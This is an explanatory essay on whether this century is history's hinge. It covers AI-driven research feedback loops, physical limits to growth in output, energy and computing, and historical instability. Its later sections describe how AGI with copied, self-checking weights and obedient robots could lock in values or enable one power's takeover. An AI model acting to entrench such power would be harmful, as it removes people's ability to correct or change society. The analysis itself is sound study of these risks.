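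In informal polls at Anthropic, some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which is more than the ninefold gain needed to reach the feedback loop's threshold in the earlier comparison. But the newest models are further ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet than Opus 4.8 was, so their threshold is higher. METR's measurement of the whole company's progress also suggests that individual employees greatly overestimate the effect, or that other steps in the research are slowing them down.

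A loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually roughly double the pace of progress. But a doubling could also be the start of a loop strong enough to sustain itself, since even an explosive loop begins slowly. One year of data isn't enough to distinguish the two. A better test would be to watch a company's progress after it stops adding researchers and chips. If progress slowed, the loop would be too weak to sustain itself, and if it kept accelerating, the loop would have passed the threshold.

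Forecasters have disagreed about how soon that could happen. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) how likely it was that growth in effective computing, which comes from both more chips and better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. But if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, each successor could still take longer to build than the last.

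### From faster AI research to faster growth

Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that people use to produce goods and services. AI learns most easily when a computer can check its answers, as in programming and mathematics. It could become far better than people at those subjects while improving slowly at running a hospital or managing a building site.

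The authors think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. Mathematicians might see several centuries' worth of theorems in a decade, while builders put up houses and power stations at nearly the same pace as before. The economy would then remain thousands of years from its physical limits. But a narrow acceleration could become a broad one if, for instance, AI found a way for machines to learn practical skills from only a few examples.

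A narrow acceleration could still give some people alive now an unusual amount of influence. If one company's AI started to improve much faster than its rivals' systems, a lead of a few months could become very large. The company, or a government that controlled it, might then make decisions that everyone else had to accept, long before the economy approached the limits of physics.

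## How near the limits of physics are

lincolnq had no doubt that technology would reach the limits of physics this century. Physicists and economists have tried to calculate when growth in output, energy use and computing power would have to end. Their answers range from a few decades to about 8,000 years, depending on the limit and on how fast people approach it.

### The size of the economy

The figure of about 8,000 years comes from compound growth. Karnofsky assumes the economy grows by 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in rich countries, and so doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times as large as today. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

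Hanson had made a similar calculation in a blog post, *Limits To Growth* (2009). He assumed that the economy would keep doubling every 15 years, or growing 4.7% a year. After 10,000 years it would be 10^200 times as large, and each atom in the galaxy would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. MacAskill's view that growth this fast can last only about 10,000 years fits this reasoning. At 2% a year, the economy would by then be 10^86 times as large, or about 10^16 present-day economies for every atom.

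The large differences between these results come from the growth rates and periods, and the number of atoms hardly matters. Karnofsky's count of 5.4 × 10^69 is deliberately generous. He starts from a high estimate of the galaxy's mass and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom, although most of the mass is dark matter. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, use a smaller mass and count only 6.5% of it as ordinary matter, which leaves about 10^68 atoms. With that count, the economy would grow to one present-day economy per atom in about 7,900 years instead of 8,100. Even with only the 10^57 atoms of the solar system, it would take about 6,600 years.

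Faster growth makes a much bigger difference. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20. An economy growing at 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, would still take about 600 years. But counting atoms gives a very loose limit, because an economy is likely to run short of energy long before it uses every atom.

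### Energy

Energy use in the United States has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), the physicist Tom Murphy asks what would happen if world energy use grew by 2.3% a year, a rate he chose because it multiplies use by ten every century. He starts from 12 terawatts (trillion watts). The table starts from about 20 terawatts, which is closer to today's figure and brings each date forward by only about 20 years.

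| Energy source | Power in terawatts | Time to reach it at 2.3% a year | Time to reach it at 30% a year | Growth needed to reach it by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 7,000 | 260 years | 22 years | 8% a year |
| All sunlight falling on Earth | 174,000 | 400 years | 35 years | 13% a year |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^14 | 1,350 years | 117 years | 51% a year |
| All the stars in the galaxy | 4 × 10^25 | 2,460 years | 213 years | impossible, as most are too far away |

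The solar panel figure excludes sunlight reflected back into space and assumes that panels turn 20% of the rest into useful power. The last row doesn't account for travel time to the stars.

Nuclear fusion would not remove these limits. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat to space only by radiating it. A hotter planet radiates more, so Earth would warm until it lost heat as fast as it gained it. Murphy calculates in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, Earth's surface would reach boiling point in about 400 years, whatever the source of the energy. If people produced as much power on Earth as the Sun does, Earth's surface would be hotter than the Sun's, because the same amount of heat would be leaving a much smaller surface.

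Serious trouble would begin much earlier. By the same physics, about 5,000 terawatts of extra heat would warm the surface by roughly 3°C, and energy use growing at 2.3% a year would produce that much heat in about 240 years. Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid this problem, because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but the amount of sunlight reaching the ground limits how much energy they can collect.

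On Murphy's assumptions, energy use on Earth has to level off within the next few centuries, which is close to the period Parfit called the hinge. To reach the same limits by 2100, energy use would have to grow by 8% to 13% a year, starting now. That is well below the 30% that counts as explosive, but about four to six times Murphy's rate of 2.3%. If growth stayed at 2.3% until 2050, it would then have to jump to about 19% a year for energy use to equal all of Earth's sunlight by 2100.

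People could also get past Earth's limits by moving industry into space. Energy use could then keep growing until it matched the Sun's total output. Reaching that point by 2100 would require growth of 51% a year. If energy use instead grew by 30% a year from 2040, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 2073 but would not match the Sun's output until about 2155. A growth explosion that began this century could therefore end in the next, and the people who made the decisive choices just before growth slowed would be our great-grandchildren.

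According to the guesses in the forum post on the control of space, people would complete a Dyson swarm between 2055 and 2120. To use all its power by then, they would have to increase their energy use by an average of 187% a year if they finish in 2055, or 38% a year if they finish in 2120.

Limits on energy, like the limit set by the number of atoms, could end growth this century only if growth first became explosive or nearly so. If people kept finding ways to do more with each unit of energy, the economy would also have to grow faster than energy use to reach the energy limits by then.

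### Computation

Computing has several limits, and the nearest applies to CMOS, the design used in nearly all chips today, in which tiny silicon switches represent ones and zeros. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that such a chip could do at most about 4.7 × 10^15 calculations per joule of energy on four-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI models can use. The estimate adds up the minimum energy needed for switching and for sending signals along the wires.

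That limit was about 200 times the efficiency of the chips of the time, which is less than eight doublings. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach the limit in about 15 years, in the late 2030s. The estimate was meant to be accurate to within a factor of ten. If the true figure were 20 or 2,000, the date would move to about 2032 or 2045.

A different kind of chip could use less energy than the best possible CMOS chip. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A calculation on that CMOS chip would use about 74,000 times as much. Each calculation erases several bits, so the real gap is smaller, but it is still large. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer that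 could run all its steps backwards would in principle not have to erase any.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated what a computer could do if the laws of physics were its only limit. His "ultimate laptop" has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. If all its mass were available as energy, quantum mechanics would allow it to perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 10^31 bits. Its temperature would be about a billion degrees.

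Lloyd calculated that computers would reach this level in about 250 years if computing performance kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law describes, though he thought this highly unlikely. The gap is a factor of about 10^40, or 133 doublings, so getting there by 2100 would require performance to double every nine months from 2000 onwards.

Building more computers only postpones the end of exponential growth in computing power. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), an essay by the philosopher Magnus Vinding, cites a calculation by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman. They found that no civilization could keep Moore's law going for more than 600 years, even if it spread through space at the speed of light. In a later lecture, Krauss put the limit for our own civilization at less than 400 years.

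AI computing could reach its limits much sooner than the rest of the economy. Suppose AI now uses 20 gigawatts, a thousandth of the world's energy use. Making chips 200 times as efficient would allow about eight more doublings, and powering AI with as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth would allow another 23. At the recent pace of one doubling every seven months, these 31 doublings would take 18 years. Using the Sun's whole output would allow growth to continue at that pace for 36 years in total. The growth of AI computing must therefore slow well before 2100, even if the rest of the economy never speeds up, and it will probably slow earlier because companies run out of money to spend on chips.

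But such a slowdown need not be permanent. If CMOS chips stopped improving in 2040 and engineers found a replacement in 2120, computing could improve quickly again, and the choices people made in the twenty-second century would matter more than those made in this one.

### Why expanding into space is not enough

Spreading to other stars would bring enormous resources, but it could not keep an economy growing at a steady percentage. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years people can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years and a volume of (4π/3)t³ cubic light-years. If matter is spread evenly, the amount within reach grows with the cube of time, as Sandberg and Manheim point out.

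The accessible volume grows with the cube of time, so after t years of expansion its growth rate is 3/t a year. That is 3% after 100 years, 2% after 150 years, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000 years. An exponentially growing economy grows by the same percentage every year, so it must eventually outgrow the sphere. Settlers could make up the difference by using each region more intensively, but only up to a limit.

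By Murphy's figures, an economy whose energy use grew by 2.3% a year would go from using the output of one star to using the output of all 100 billion or so stars in the galaxy in only 1,100 years. But a spacecraft traveling at the speed of light would need about 60,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy. A gap of about a million light-years separates the Milky Way and its small satellite galaxies from Andromeda, the next large galaxy. Over even longer periods, the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

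Sandberg and Manheim also estimate how much an investment made today could return over the next 100,000 years. They imagine that people instantly turn the mass of the galaxy into human beings, about 4 × 10^40 of them, each producing a million dollars' worth of goods a year. The return would be about 0.08% a year. If each person produced as much as the whole world does today, it would rise to 0.1%, and if each produced 10^100 dollars' worth a year, it would still be only 0.3%. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 100,000 years would become 10^860 times as large.

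They conclude that growth must eventually change from exponential to something much slower, and that this change is a hinge "of a sort". But they stress that, unlike MacAskill's reasons for taking the hinge hypothesis seriously, their argument gives no reason to think the hinge is close. An explosion would make the change come sooner, because an economy growing by 30% a year would soon need more resources than even a fleet traveling at the speed of light could reach.

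### Whether value can grow without matter

Most of these limits apply to physical things, whereas economic growth measures the value of what people produce. The economist Bryan Caplan made this objection to Hanson in an Econlib post (2009), writing that "Economics is about value, not matter". If people enjoyed virtual worlds as much as real ones, he saw no reason why the economy couldn't grow forever inside simulations, which wouldn't have to be accurate down to the atom. One reader replied that simulations run on computers made of matter, so the number of virtual worlds can't keep growing exponentially either. Each world might still become more and more valuable.

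Hanson answered by asking what people would give up for such a world. Suppose a very poor person's satisfaction rises with the square root of their income, so that four times the income makes them twice as satisfied. They can either take a guaranteed twentyfold rise, which brings them to today's average income, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive 10^140 times their income only if every die shows a one. The guaranteed rise multiplies their satisfaction by about 4.5. The gamble multiplies it by 10^70 with a probability of 10^-69, which averages to 10, so they should choose the dice. Hanson thought no experience could be good enough to make a human prefer that gamble.

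In a second Econlib post, Caplan imagined a universe containing one person and an excellent virtual reality machine, in which whatever the person thought of would happen. He asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living was *infinitely* greater than ours. Hanson asked whether anyone would give up half of their income for an arbitrarily small chance of living like that. A reader added that satisfying infinitely many desires need not bring infinite satisfaction. If people satisfy their strongest desires first and each one adds half as much as the last, the total never exceeds twice the value of the first.

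In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky tries to give Caplan's side every advantage. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, that every second of a "perfect year" is just as good, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having a perfect year. Growth of 2% a year would produce that much value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150 because he uses ten times too many seconds in a year, which adds little more than a century.) After another 1,200 years of growth at the same rate, each person would need a year 20 billion times as good as the perfect one.

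Karnofsky concedes that this doesn't prove growth impossible. He thinks that if people learned to create so much value, they would probably do it by discovering what makes experiences valuable and quickly arranging matter to produce them. The economy would then grow rapidly towards its limit, rather than at 2% a year for 10,000 years.

Both men illustrate the numbers by asking what chances a person would take, but people's attitudes to risk may not measure value very well. The average American is perhaps fifty times as rich as the average ancient Roman was, yet few Americans would accept a 98% chance of death to avoid living in ancient Rome. Income can grow fiftyfold without life becoming fifty times as good, so an economy could in principle be 10^70 times as large, by the usual measures, without anyone being 10^70 times as happy. Karnofsky avoids this problem by assuming that growth means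 a real increase in everything valuable about the world's output. If some measured growth is not real in this sense, measured growth could last longer than his calculation suggests.

Toby Ord raised a different difficulty in comments on Hanson's post. Even if a region of space can be in only finitely many states, and each state has finite value, nobody knows how high the maximum is. A mind that used a million times as much computation as a human brain might have far more than a million times as much welfare. Ord also left open the possibility that some arrangement of matter has infinite value.

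Sandberg and Manheim reject the idea that value could be infinite, because valuing is done by physical brains, which can be in only finitely many states. But their figures support Ord's point about how high the limit might be. They calculate that the Milky Way could in theory store 10^134 bits, enough to write down a number with 3 × 10^133 digits. By comparison, 10^860 has only 861 digits. If value could be as large as any number the galaxy could record, growth of 2% a year would not reach the limit for about 10^135 years. Sandberg and Manheim doubt that any sensible idea of value consists of storing huge numbers, but physics cannot settle that question, because it is about what is worth wanting.

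### Growth on a fixed supply of energy

Murphy argues that growth would slow much earlier even if people valued things that need very little energy. Energy now makes up roughly 10% of the economy. If its supply stayed fixed while everything else grew, its share would fall to 1%, then 0.1%. Eventually one rich person could buy the whole supply, leaving everyone else without food. People would bid up the price first, so Murphy thinks the share must have a minimum. If that minimum were 1%, the economy could grow only tenfold after energy use leveled off, which would take 116 years at 2% a year.

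Greater efficiency would add a little more time. In *Can Economic Growth Last?*, Murphy estimates that people could roughly double the benefit they get from each unit of energy. Power stations that burn fuel can't get much more than twice as efficient, and many electric motors are already about 90% efficient. If efficiency improved by about 1% a year, the gains would run out in around 70 years.

The price floor is the weaker part of this argument. Murphy partly admits this when he says that an end to economic growth follows less directly from physics than an end to growth in energy use. Food is as essential as energy, yet in rich countries farming has shrunk from most of the economy to a few percent or less without anyone buying up all the food. Murphy also concedes that people could keep improving the quality of life without using more energy, perhaps for thousands of years, though he doubts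 they could improve it by 2% a year.

The hinge question, though, depends mainly on how much change continues after energy use levels off. Murphy's economist suggests that chefs could go on inventing more beautiful desserts for centuries. That would count as growth, but it would hardly disrupt governments or values. New kinds of minds, or virtual worlds in which people adopted new ways of life, could disrupt both. If Caplan is right that this sort of growth could continue without more matter, people in later centuries may still face important choices after physical growth has stopped.

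### Slowdowns that come before the limits

Growth could also slow this century for reasons other than physical limits. The most predictable is the end of population growth. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, discusses a peak of about 10.5 billion people. He expects people at the peak to have more energy each than they do today, and living standards to keep rising unless there is a disaster such as a nuclear war. He thinks even climate change will probably only slow the improvement. His view contrasts with that of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would always outgrow the food supply.

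The effect on invention could take longer to appear. Suppose technology improves by 1% this year and each doubling of technology makes the next percentage improvement twice as hard, as in the standard growth model with a β of 1. If the number of researchers stays the same, the first doubling will take about 100 years and the second about 200. If the number falls by 0.5% a year, the first doubling will take about 140 years, and technology will never be more than three times as good as it is now.

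People living through a slowdown caused by population decline might believe they had reached the limits of what is possible, until higher birth rates or machines that could do research restarted progress. Population decline therefore makes a slowdown this century more likely without making this century the hinge.

Vinding's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the growth rate of the world economy may have peaked for good between about 1960 and 1980. On his figures, growth fell from nearly 6% a year in 1965 to about 3.5% in 2012, even though the economy doubled three times in between. In earlier history, three doublings had always brought faster growth, apart from short-lived fluctuations. He doesn't claim this is certain, but he thinks anyone more than 90% sure that growth will one day exceed that peak is overconfident.

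Vinding illustrates the idea with a simple model in which growth falls after 1965 in roughly the way it rose before. The modeled growth rate drops to 1.8% in 2037, 1% in 2082 and 0.13% in 2992. World output by then would be only 32 times its 2012 level, or five doublings, whereas Karnofsky's limit is more than 230 doublings away. The model fits the past only loosely. It implies that growth in 2012 matched growth in about 1900, but Vinding's main figures are 3.5% for 2012 and 2.5% for 1900.

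He also suggested in 2017 that progress in computing might have peaked between about 1990 and 2005. Total AI computing power has grown extremely fast since then, but much of that growth came from companies buying more chips, so it doesn't show that chips are improving faster than before.

A peak in growth could support several dates for the hinge. Vinding compares civilization to a balloon with shifting patterns on its surface. The patterns present while the balloon inflates grow with it, so they leave a larger mark than later ones. If people have the most influence when the *percentage* growth rate is highest, and that rate peaked in 1965, the hinge is already in the past.

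But Vinding says it is far from clear that influence works this way. It might instead depend on how much output the world adds each year. In his model, this rises from $2.1 trillion in 2012 to $2.9 trillion in 2082, and then hardly changes for 900 years, so the twenty-first century would have no advantage over the next nine. Or people might have had the most influence when few others were alive, which would favor a much earlier date.

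Vinding's model would fail completely if Hanson's next growth mode arrived. The economy would double every 15 days, so the 10,000 years of growth in Hanson's calculation would take about 27 years. If energy use grew at the same rate, it would rise from 20 terawatts to the entire output of the Sun in less than two years, so physical limits would slow growth almost as soon as the new mode began.

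## Whether a slowdown would lock in what had been settled

The case for this century assumes that whatever people have settled by the time technology slows down will last, but lincolnq did not explain why it would. Laws, religions and borders can change without new technology, so people could in principle keep changing society for thousands of years after the last important discovery.

### Why an end to invention might calm society

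The best reason to think a slowdown would lock in what had been settled is that new technology has been a major cause of upheaval. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the most extreme examples, and they list five waves of invention since 1770, from coal and steam to computers and telecommunications. Each wave creates new industries, whose owners and workers can gain power at the expense of others. A single weapon can have a similar effect. Nuclear weapons do little for the economy, but they changed how great powers think about fighting each other.

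At technological maturity, no new invention could upset society in this way. Forethought adds that such upheavals would become rarer well before then, because fewer inventions would remain to be made. Rulers would also make fewer mistakes, since advanced AI could forecast the effects of their decisions much further ahead, and droughts and diseases would be less likely to surprise them.

A plateau could also change what governments want. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post about one of the least developed parts of his case, Karnofsky notes that most governments today see their job as improving people's lives, which gives them a reason to accept change. If little were left to improve, they might prefer to keep things the same.

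The size of this effect depends on what else brings governments down. Suppose new technology would topple the average government once every 100 years, and all other causes together would do so once every 200. With both at work, governments would last about 67 years on average. If invention stopped, they would last 200 years, three times as long but still far from permanent.

### Upheaval in societies with slow technology

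Many societies went through upheaval while their technology changed slowly, which is evidence against the view that new technology caused nearly all upheaval. For example, no important invention explains why the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, vanished. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them in 1209. According to Forethought, the crusade lasted twenty years and killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

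The sect never recovered from the crusade, but the Church that defeated it could not keep its own position. The Reformation split western Christianity less than two centuries after 1350. Even with medieval technology, people could sometimes destroy a religion permanently, but keeping one in power was much harder.

England's official religion changed even faster. Henry VIII broke with the pope in 1534. His daughter Mary I, who became queen in 1553, restored Catholicism, burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Mass. She died in 1558, and within a year her half-sister Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass. Both reversals happened because a new queen disagreed with her predecessor about religion. The printing press had contributed to the Reformation by helping to spread Protestant ideas, but no invention between 1553 and 1559 could account for two reversals in six years.

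*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* uses a computer simulation to study how long farming states in the Old World lasted. In the simulation, a state collapses when population growth leaves too few positions for its elite. The first states take about 500 years to reach this point. Later ones start with more people and last only about 200 years, which is close to the cycle length researchers have found in real states. About 30% of the simulated states collapse from within, and their neighbors annex the rest. The largest empires have few rivals strong enough to invade them, but they all collapse from within.

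Real societies have also shrunk because they failed to develop institutions that could govern a larger territory, or failed to adapt when conditions changed. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* finds such declines throughout history, although increases in size and complexity were more common.

However, none of these societies had reached a plateau, because their technology was still changing slowly. *Rise of the war machines*, a study of almost 10,000 years of military technology, finds that advances such as ironworking and horse riding led to further changes in how people fought. If mounted soldiers conquered a kingdom, technology was partly responsible, even if people had been riding horses for centuries. The study examines what made weapons improve, not how many states fell because of them, so it doesn't show how much calmer history would have been without new weapons.

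Still, Mary's death and the rivalry among elites in the simulation would have mattered just as much if all invention had stopped. A plateau would probably make politics calmer, but nothing would become permanent until something else removed these other causes of change.

### What has kept societies changing

Past instability doesn't prove that the future will be unstable. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill compares civilization to a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably while the wheel is spinning but always comes to rest in one slot. The comparison is only useful if something will make civilization settle too.

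Karnofsky asks why emperors and dictators who wanted to keep their societies the same forever never managed it. He lists several causes of change that advanced technology could weaken or remove. Some of his examples involve digital people, human-like minds that run on computers.

| Cause of change | How it has changed societies | How technology could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Aging and death | Power passes to someone else when a ruler dies | Rulers could stop aging or become digital people |
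| Population turnover | Each generation replaces the last and brings different values | If nobody died and there was no room for more people, the population would hardly change |
| Chaos | Governments can't see or control most of what happens | Governments could watch everything and use copies of trusted people to enforce their rules |
| Natural events | Changes in climate and shortages of resources disrupt societies | People could prevent or manage most of them, and digital people would need few resources |
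| The search for improvement | Governments change things to make people's lives better | Less would be left to improve, and governments would have more control over the result |

Mary I's restoration of Catholicism in England might have lasted if she had outlived her sister Elizabeth. To show how much depends on death, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had copied his mind onto a computer in the 1950s. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If no foreign power had interfered, such a government might have lasted forever.

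Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is much harder to remove, because a government with complete control at home could still lose a war. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research that applies mathematical models to history, describes work by Peter Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets that treats warfare as the main driver of hierarchical societies and very large empires.

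Karnofsky suggests three ways this competition could end. The first country to develop AI that automates research might use a lead of a few months to get several centuries ahead in technology, and then take over. The major powers might instead divide up territory and promise never to attack each other. Or defense might become so much easier than attack that nobody would try to conquer anyone, which he thinks could happen between settlements in space.

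Castles and trenches once favored defenders, but only until people found better ways of attacking them. If technology reached a plateau and no more weapons remained to invent, whichever side had the advantage would keep it. Borders might never move again if defenders had it, while countries could go on conquering each other forever if attackers did.

Competition could also lock in a way of life that nobody had chosen. Karnofsky discusses a criticism of his view from the blog Overcoming Bias, which argues that the population will grow until nearly everyone has to work constantly just to survive. In such a world, the most productive and aggressive beings would spread at the expense of the rest, and life would stay much the same even if governments rose and fell.

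### How AI could preserve and enforce values

The most detailed case for lock-in concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve almost any set of values exactly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They define global value lock-in as a situation in which every powerful group has come to hold values from a much smaller range than before and is very unlikely ever to adopt values outside that range.

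Forethought explains the argument by imagining a single world power that wants to keep a constitution in force forever. It would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. A written constitution leaves room for later judges to disagree about what its words mean, but the AGI would contain much more detail about how its makers wanted to apply them.

The government would then store copies of the AGI's weights in many places. Computers can copy these numbers exactly and compare the copies to find mistakes. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of developing an error each year, and once a year a machine resets every copy to the version most of them share. A single copy would last about a century on average. With three copies, most would have errors in the same year about once in 3,400 years, and with eleven, about once in two billion years.

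Next, the government would give the AGI the power to enforce the constitution. The AGI might run the country itself, or every police and military robot might obey the constitution and ask the AGI to settle disputes. These machines would also watch for anyone trying to build robots that did not obey the constitution.

The last danger is that the AGI's goals could drift as it learned. To prevent this, the government would regularly load the original version and have it check whether later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

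This could work without a world government. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could check that the other's military machines would obey it. That check would require much better ways of working out an AI's goals from its weights than researchers have now.

Copying protects against random errors, but not against an error that every copy shares. If the engineers gave the AGI a slightly wrong goal, all eleven copies would have it, and comparing them would only help preserve the mistake. The original AGI might also have no sensible answer to a question its makers never imagined, such as whether a new kind of mind should count as a citizen. A technological plateau would help with this second problem, because fewer such questions would arise.

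Finnveden and colleagues also make a claim about what would be technologically feasible. Whether lock-in would happen depends on whether someone wanted it and gained enough power to bring it about. Karnofsky's case is not independent support for theirs, because he bases the claim that digital systems could be this stable on informal notes by Riedel, one of Finnveden's co-authors.

### Whether anyone would use this power

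Karnofsky points out that an open society can choose lock-in at any time but may never be able to reverse it. Suppose an open society has a 1% chance of lock-in per century. The chance that it has locked itself in is 63% after 10,000 years and over 99% after 50,000 years. Lock-in is then almost certain eventually, but the chance that it happens this century is only 1%.

Karnofsky adds that digital people might think much faster than we do. If they thought a thousand times as fast, they would experience a century in about five weeks and 10,000 years in a decade. A society of mostly digital people could therefore go through many political changes before 2100, and any of them might be the last.

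MacAskill gives several reasons to expect rulers to try to lock in their power or values. They have often tried, as the persecution of the Cathars and the laws of Mary and Elizabeth show. Rulers who expected to live for thousands of years would have a selfish reason to keep their positions, even if they didn't care what happened after their deaths. Rapid progress in AI might also make weapons such as engineered viruses widely available, and governments could use surveillance to prevent attacks and to protect themselves from opponents. Even people with good intentions might think it reckless to leave society open to a future fascist takeover.

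Rulers could secure permanent power in stages. In what Forethought calls lock-in escape velocity, a world government that is very likely to stay in power for ten years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. For its power to be permanent, each stage must make the next one safer as well as longer. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it has only a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually fall. If its risk of failure instead starts at 10% and halves at each stage, it has an 81% chance of lasting forever.

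MacAskill thinks this process could already have begun. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, with amendments, for more than two centuries. If the country builds superintelligent AI first and uses it to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders will have steered the long-run future in a direction they would have liked. But they could not have known about AI, so by MacAskill's definition their time would have been pivotal but not necessarily influential.

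Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. People might design their successors to share the moral views of the time, or gain the ability to change their own beliefs and desires precisely. A religious believer might choose never to doubt again, and others might face pressure to make themselves permanently loyal to their community's values. A dictator who could design citizens would not need to spy on them, because they would sincerely support the government.

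Past attempts show that many rulers want lasting power, but not that they would get it. Most attempts failed, usually because of the causes Karnofsky lists. The case for lock-in depends on new technology removing those causes before rivals or reformers can use the same technology to prevent lock-in.

### MacAskill's estimate and his earlier doubts

MacAskill wrote the 2025 essay to answer the objection that nothing people do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, will predictably affect the distant future. He expects variance to fall by one-third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. He thought AGI would probably arrive in time, and cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave it a 77% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

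A fall of a third in the expected variance could mean different things. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, and each is equally likely. The estimate could mean that this century has a one-in-three chance of settling the question completely and otherwise settles nothing. Or it could mean that this century is certain to make one outcome more likely, raising its probability from 50% to about 79%. Only the first case involves any risk of complete lock-in by 2100.

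MacAskill considered value lock-in in his 2020 paper but still concluded that the most influential people had probably not been born yet. The essay's bibliography does not list that paper, but he explained part of his change of mind in an 80,000 Hours interview earlier in 2025.

He said he used to rely on what forecasters call the outside view. It seemed very unlikely that anyone would live at the most crucial moment in history, and technology had advanced steadily for a century. Since then he had been informally comparing it with the inside view, which works from the causes of a particular change. He thought the inside view had given better predictions of the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. The evidence about AI had also become much stronger, because researchers could now test how well models did machine learning research.

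This comparison is weak evidence, because he kept no formal record, and successful predictions are easier to remember than failed ones. He also acknowledged that superforecasters did not share many of his new views. The comparison helps explain why he expects AGI sooner, but it doesn't answer his earlier argument that later people will know more and so be able to do more good.

In a footnote to the 2020 paper, MacAskill notes that people in earlier centuries are more likely to be alive before any extinction or lock-in, but he doesn't count this as part of their influence. Following a model of charitable giving by the economist Philip Trammell, he treats the risk of extinction or lock-in as a separate reason to care less about later dates. He can therefore consistently believe both that a later century would be more influential if its choices were still open and that there is a serious chance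 they won't be.

The risk of lock-in can still determine when it is best to spend money. There might be a one-in-three chance that lock-in before 2100 will leave a successor with nothing useful to do. Ignoring any growth in the fund, waiting would then be worthwhile only if a successor could do more than 1.5 times as much good per unit of resources as we can now, if lock-in hasn't happened. Unlike the risk itself, the chance to influence *what* gets locked in adds to the influence of people alive now.

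### Plateaus with and without enforcement

The effect of a slowdown depends on whether anyone has the technology to enforce their values when it happens.

| | No technology that can enforce values | Technology that can enforce values |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology still advancing** | Inventions, deaths and wars keep changing society, although some early choices last | Lock-in is possible if those in power can control new inventions and defeat their rivals |
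| **Technological plateau** | Society is probably calmer, but governments and values keep changing | Lock-in is easiest, but people could still choose to keep society open |

Most of recorded history belongs in the top left. Some choices have lasted even there, because changing them would be inconvenient. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from a typewriter patent of 1878 and has survived the arrival of electronics, computers and the internet. It persists without enforcement because people have already learned to use it. Moral codes and systems of government matter much more to the long-run future than a keyboard does, and they attract far more determined opponents.

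We should expect the bottom-left case if nobody has developed AGI and growth fades this century because populations shrink or ideas become too hard to find. Rulers would still grow old and die, and they could not choose their successors' values, so a plateau is not *sufficient* for lock-in.

A slowdown is not *necessary* for lock-in either. In the top right, a world government with AGI would only have to stop anyone from using a new discovery against it. It might do this by banning dangerous research, in which case the slowdown would result from lock-in rather than cause it.

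The argument for this century therefore needs more than the slowdown that lincolnq describes. Someone must also gain the power to enforce their values by about the time technology slows down, and then use it. This is much more plausible if growth ends after an AI-driven explosion, because the same AI could provide the means of enforcement. But the decisive moment would then be when someone first gained that power, which could come decades or centuries before anyone reached the limits of physics.

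### Time to reflect after a plateau

A slowdown could also give people time to correct their mistakes, the opposite of what lincolnq expects. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill imagines a century of technological progress squeezed into ten years, with people thinking no faster than they do now. If that had happened to the century after 1925, only three months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. He cites Robert Kennedy, who took part in the decisions during the crisis, as saying that with so little time the Americans would probably have acted more aggressively.

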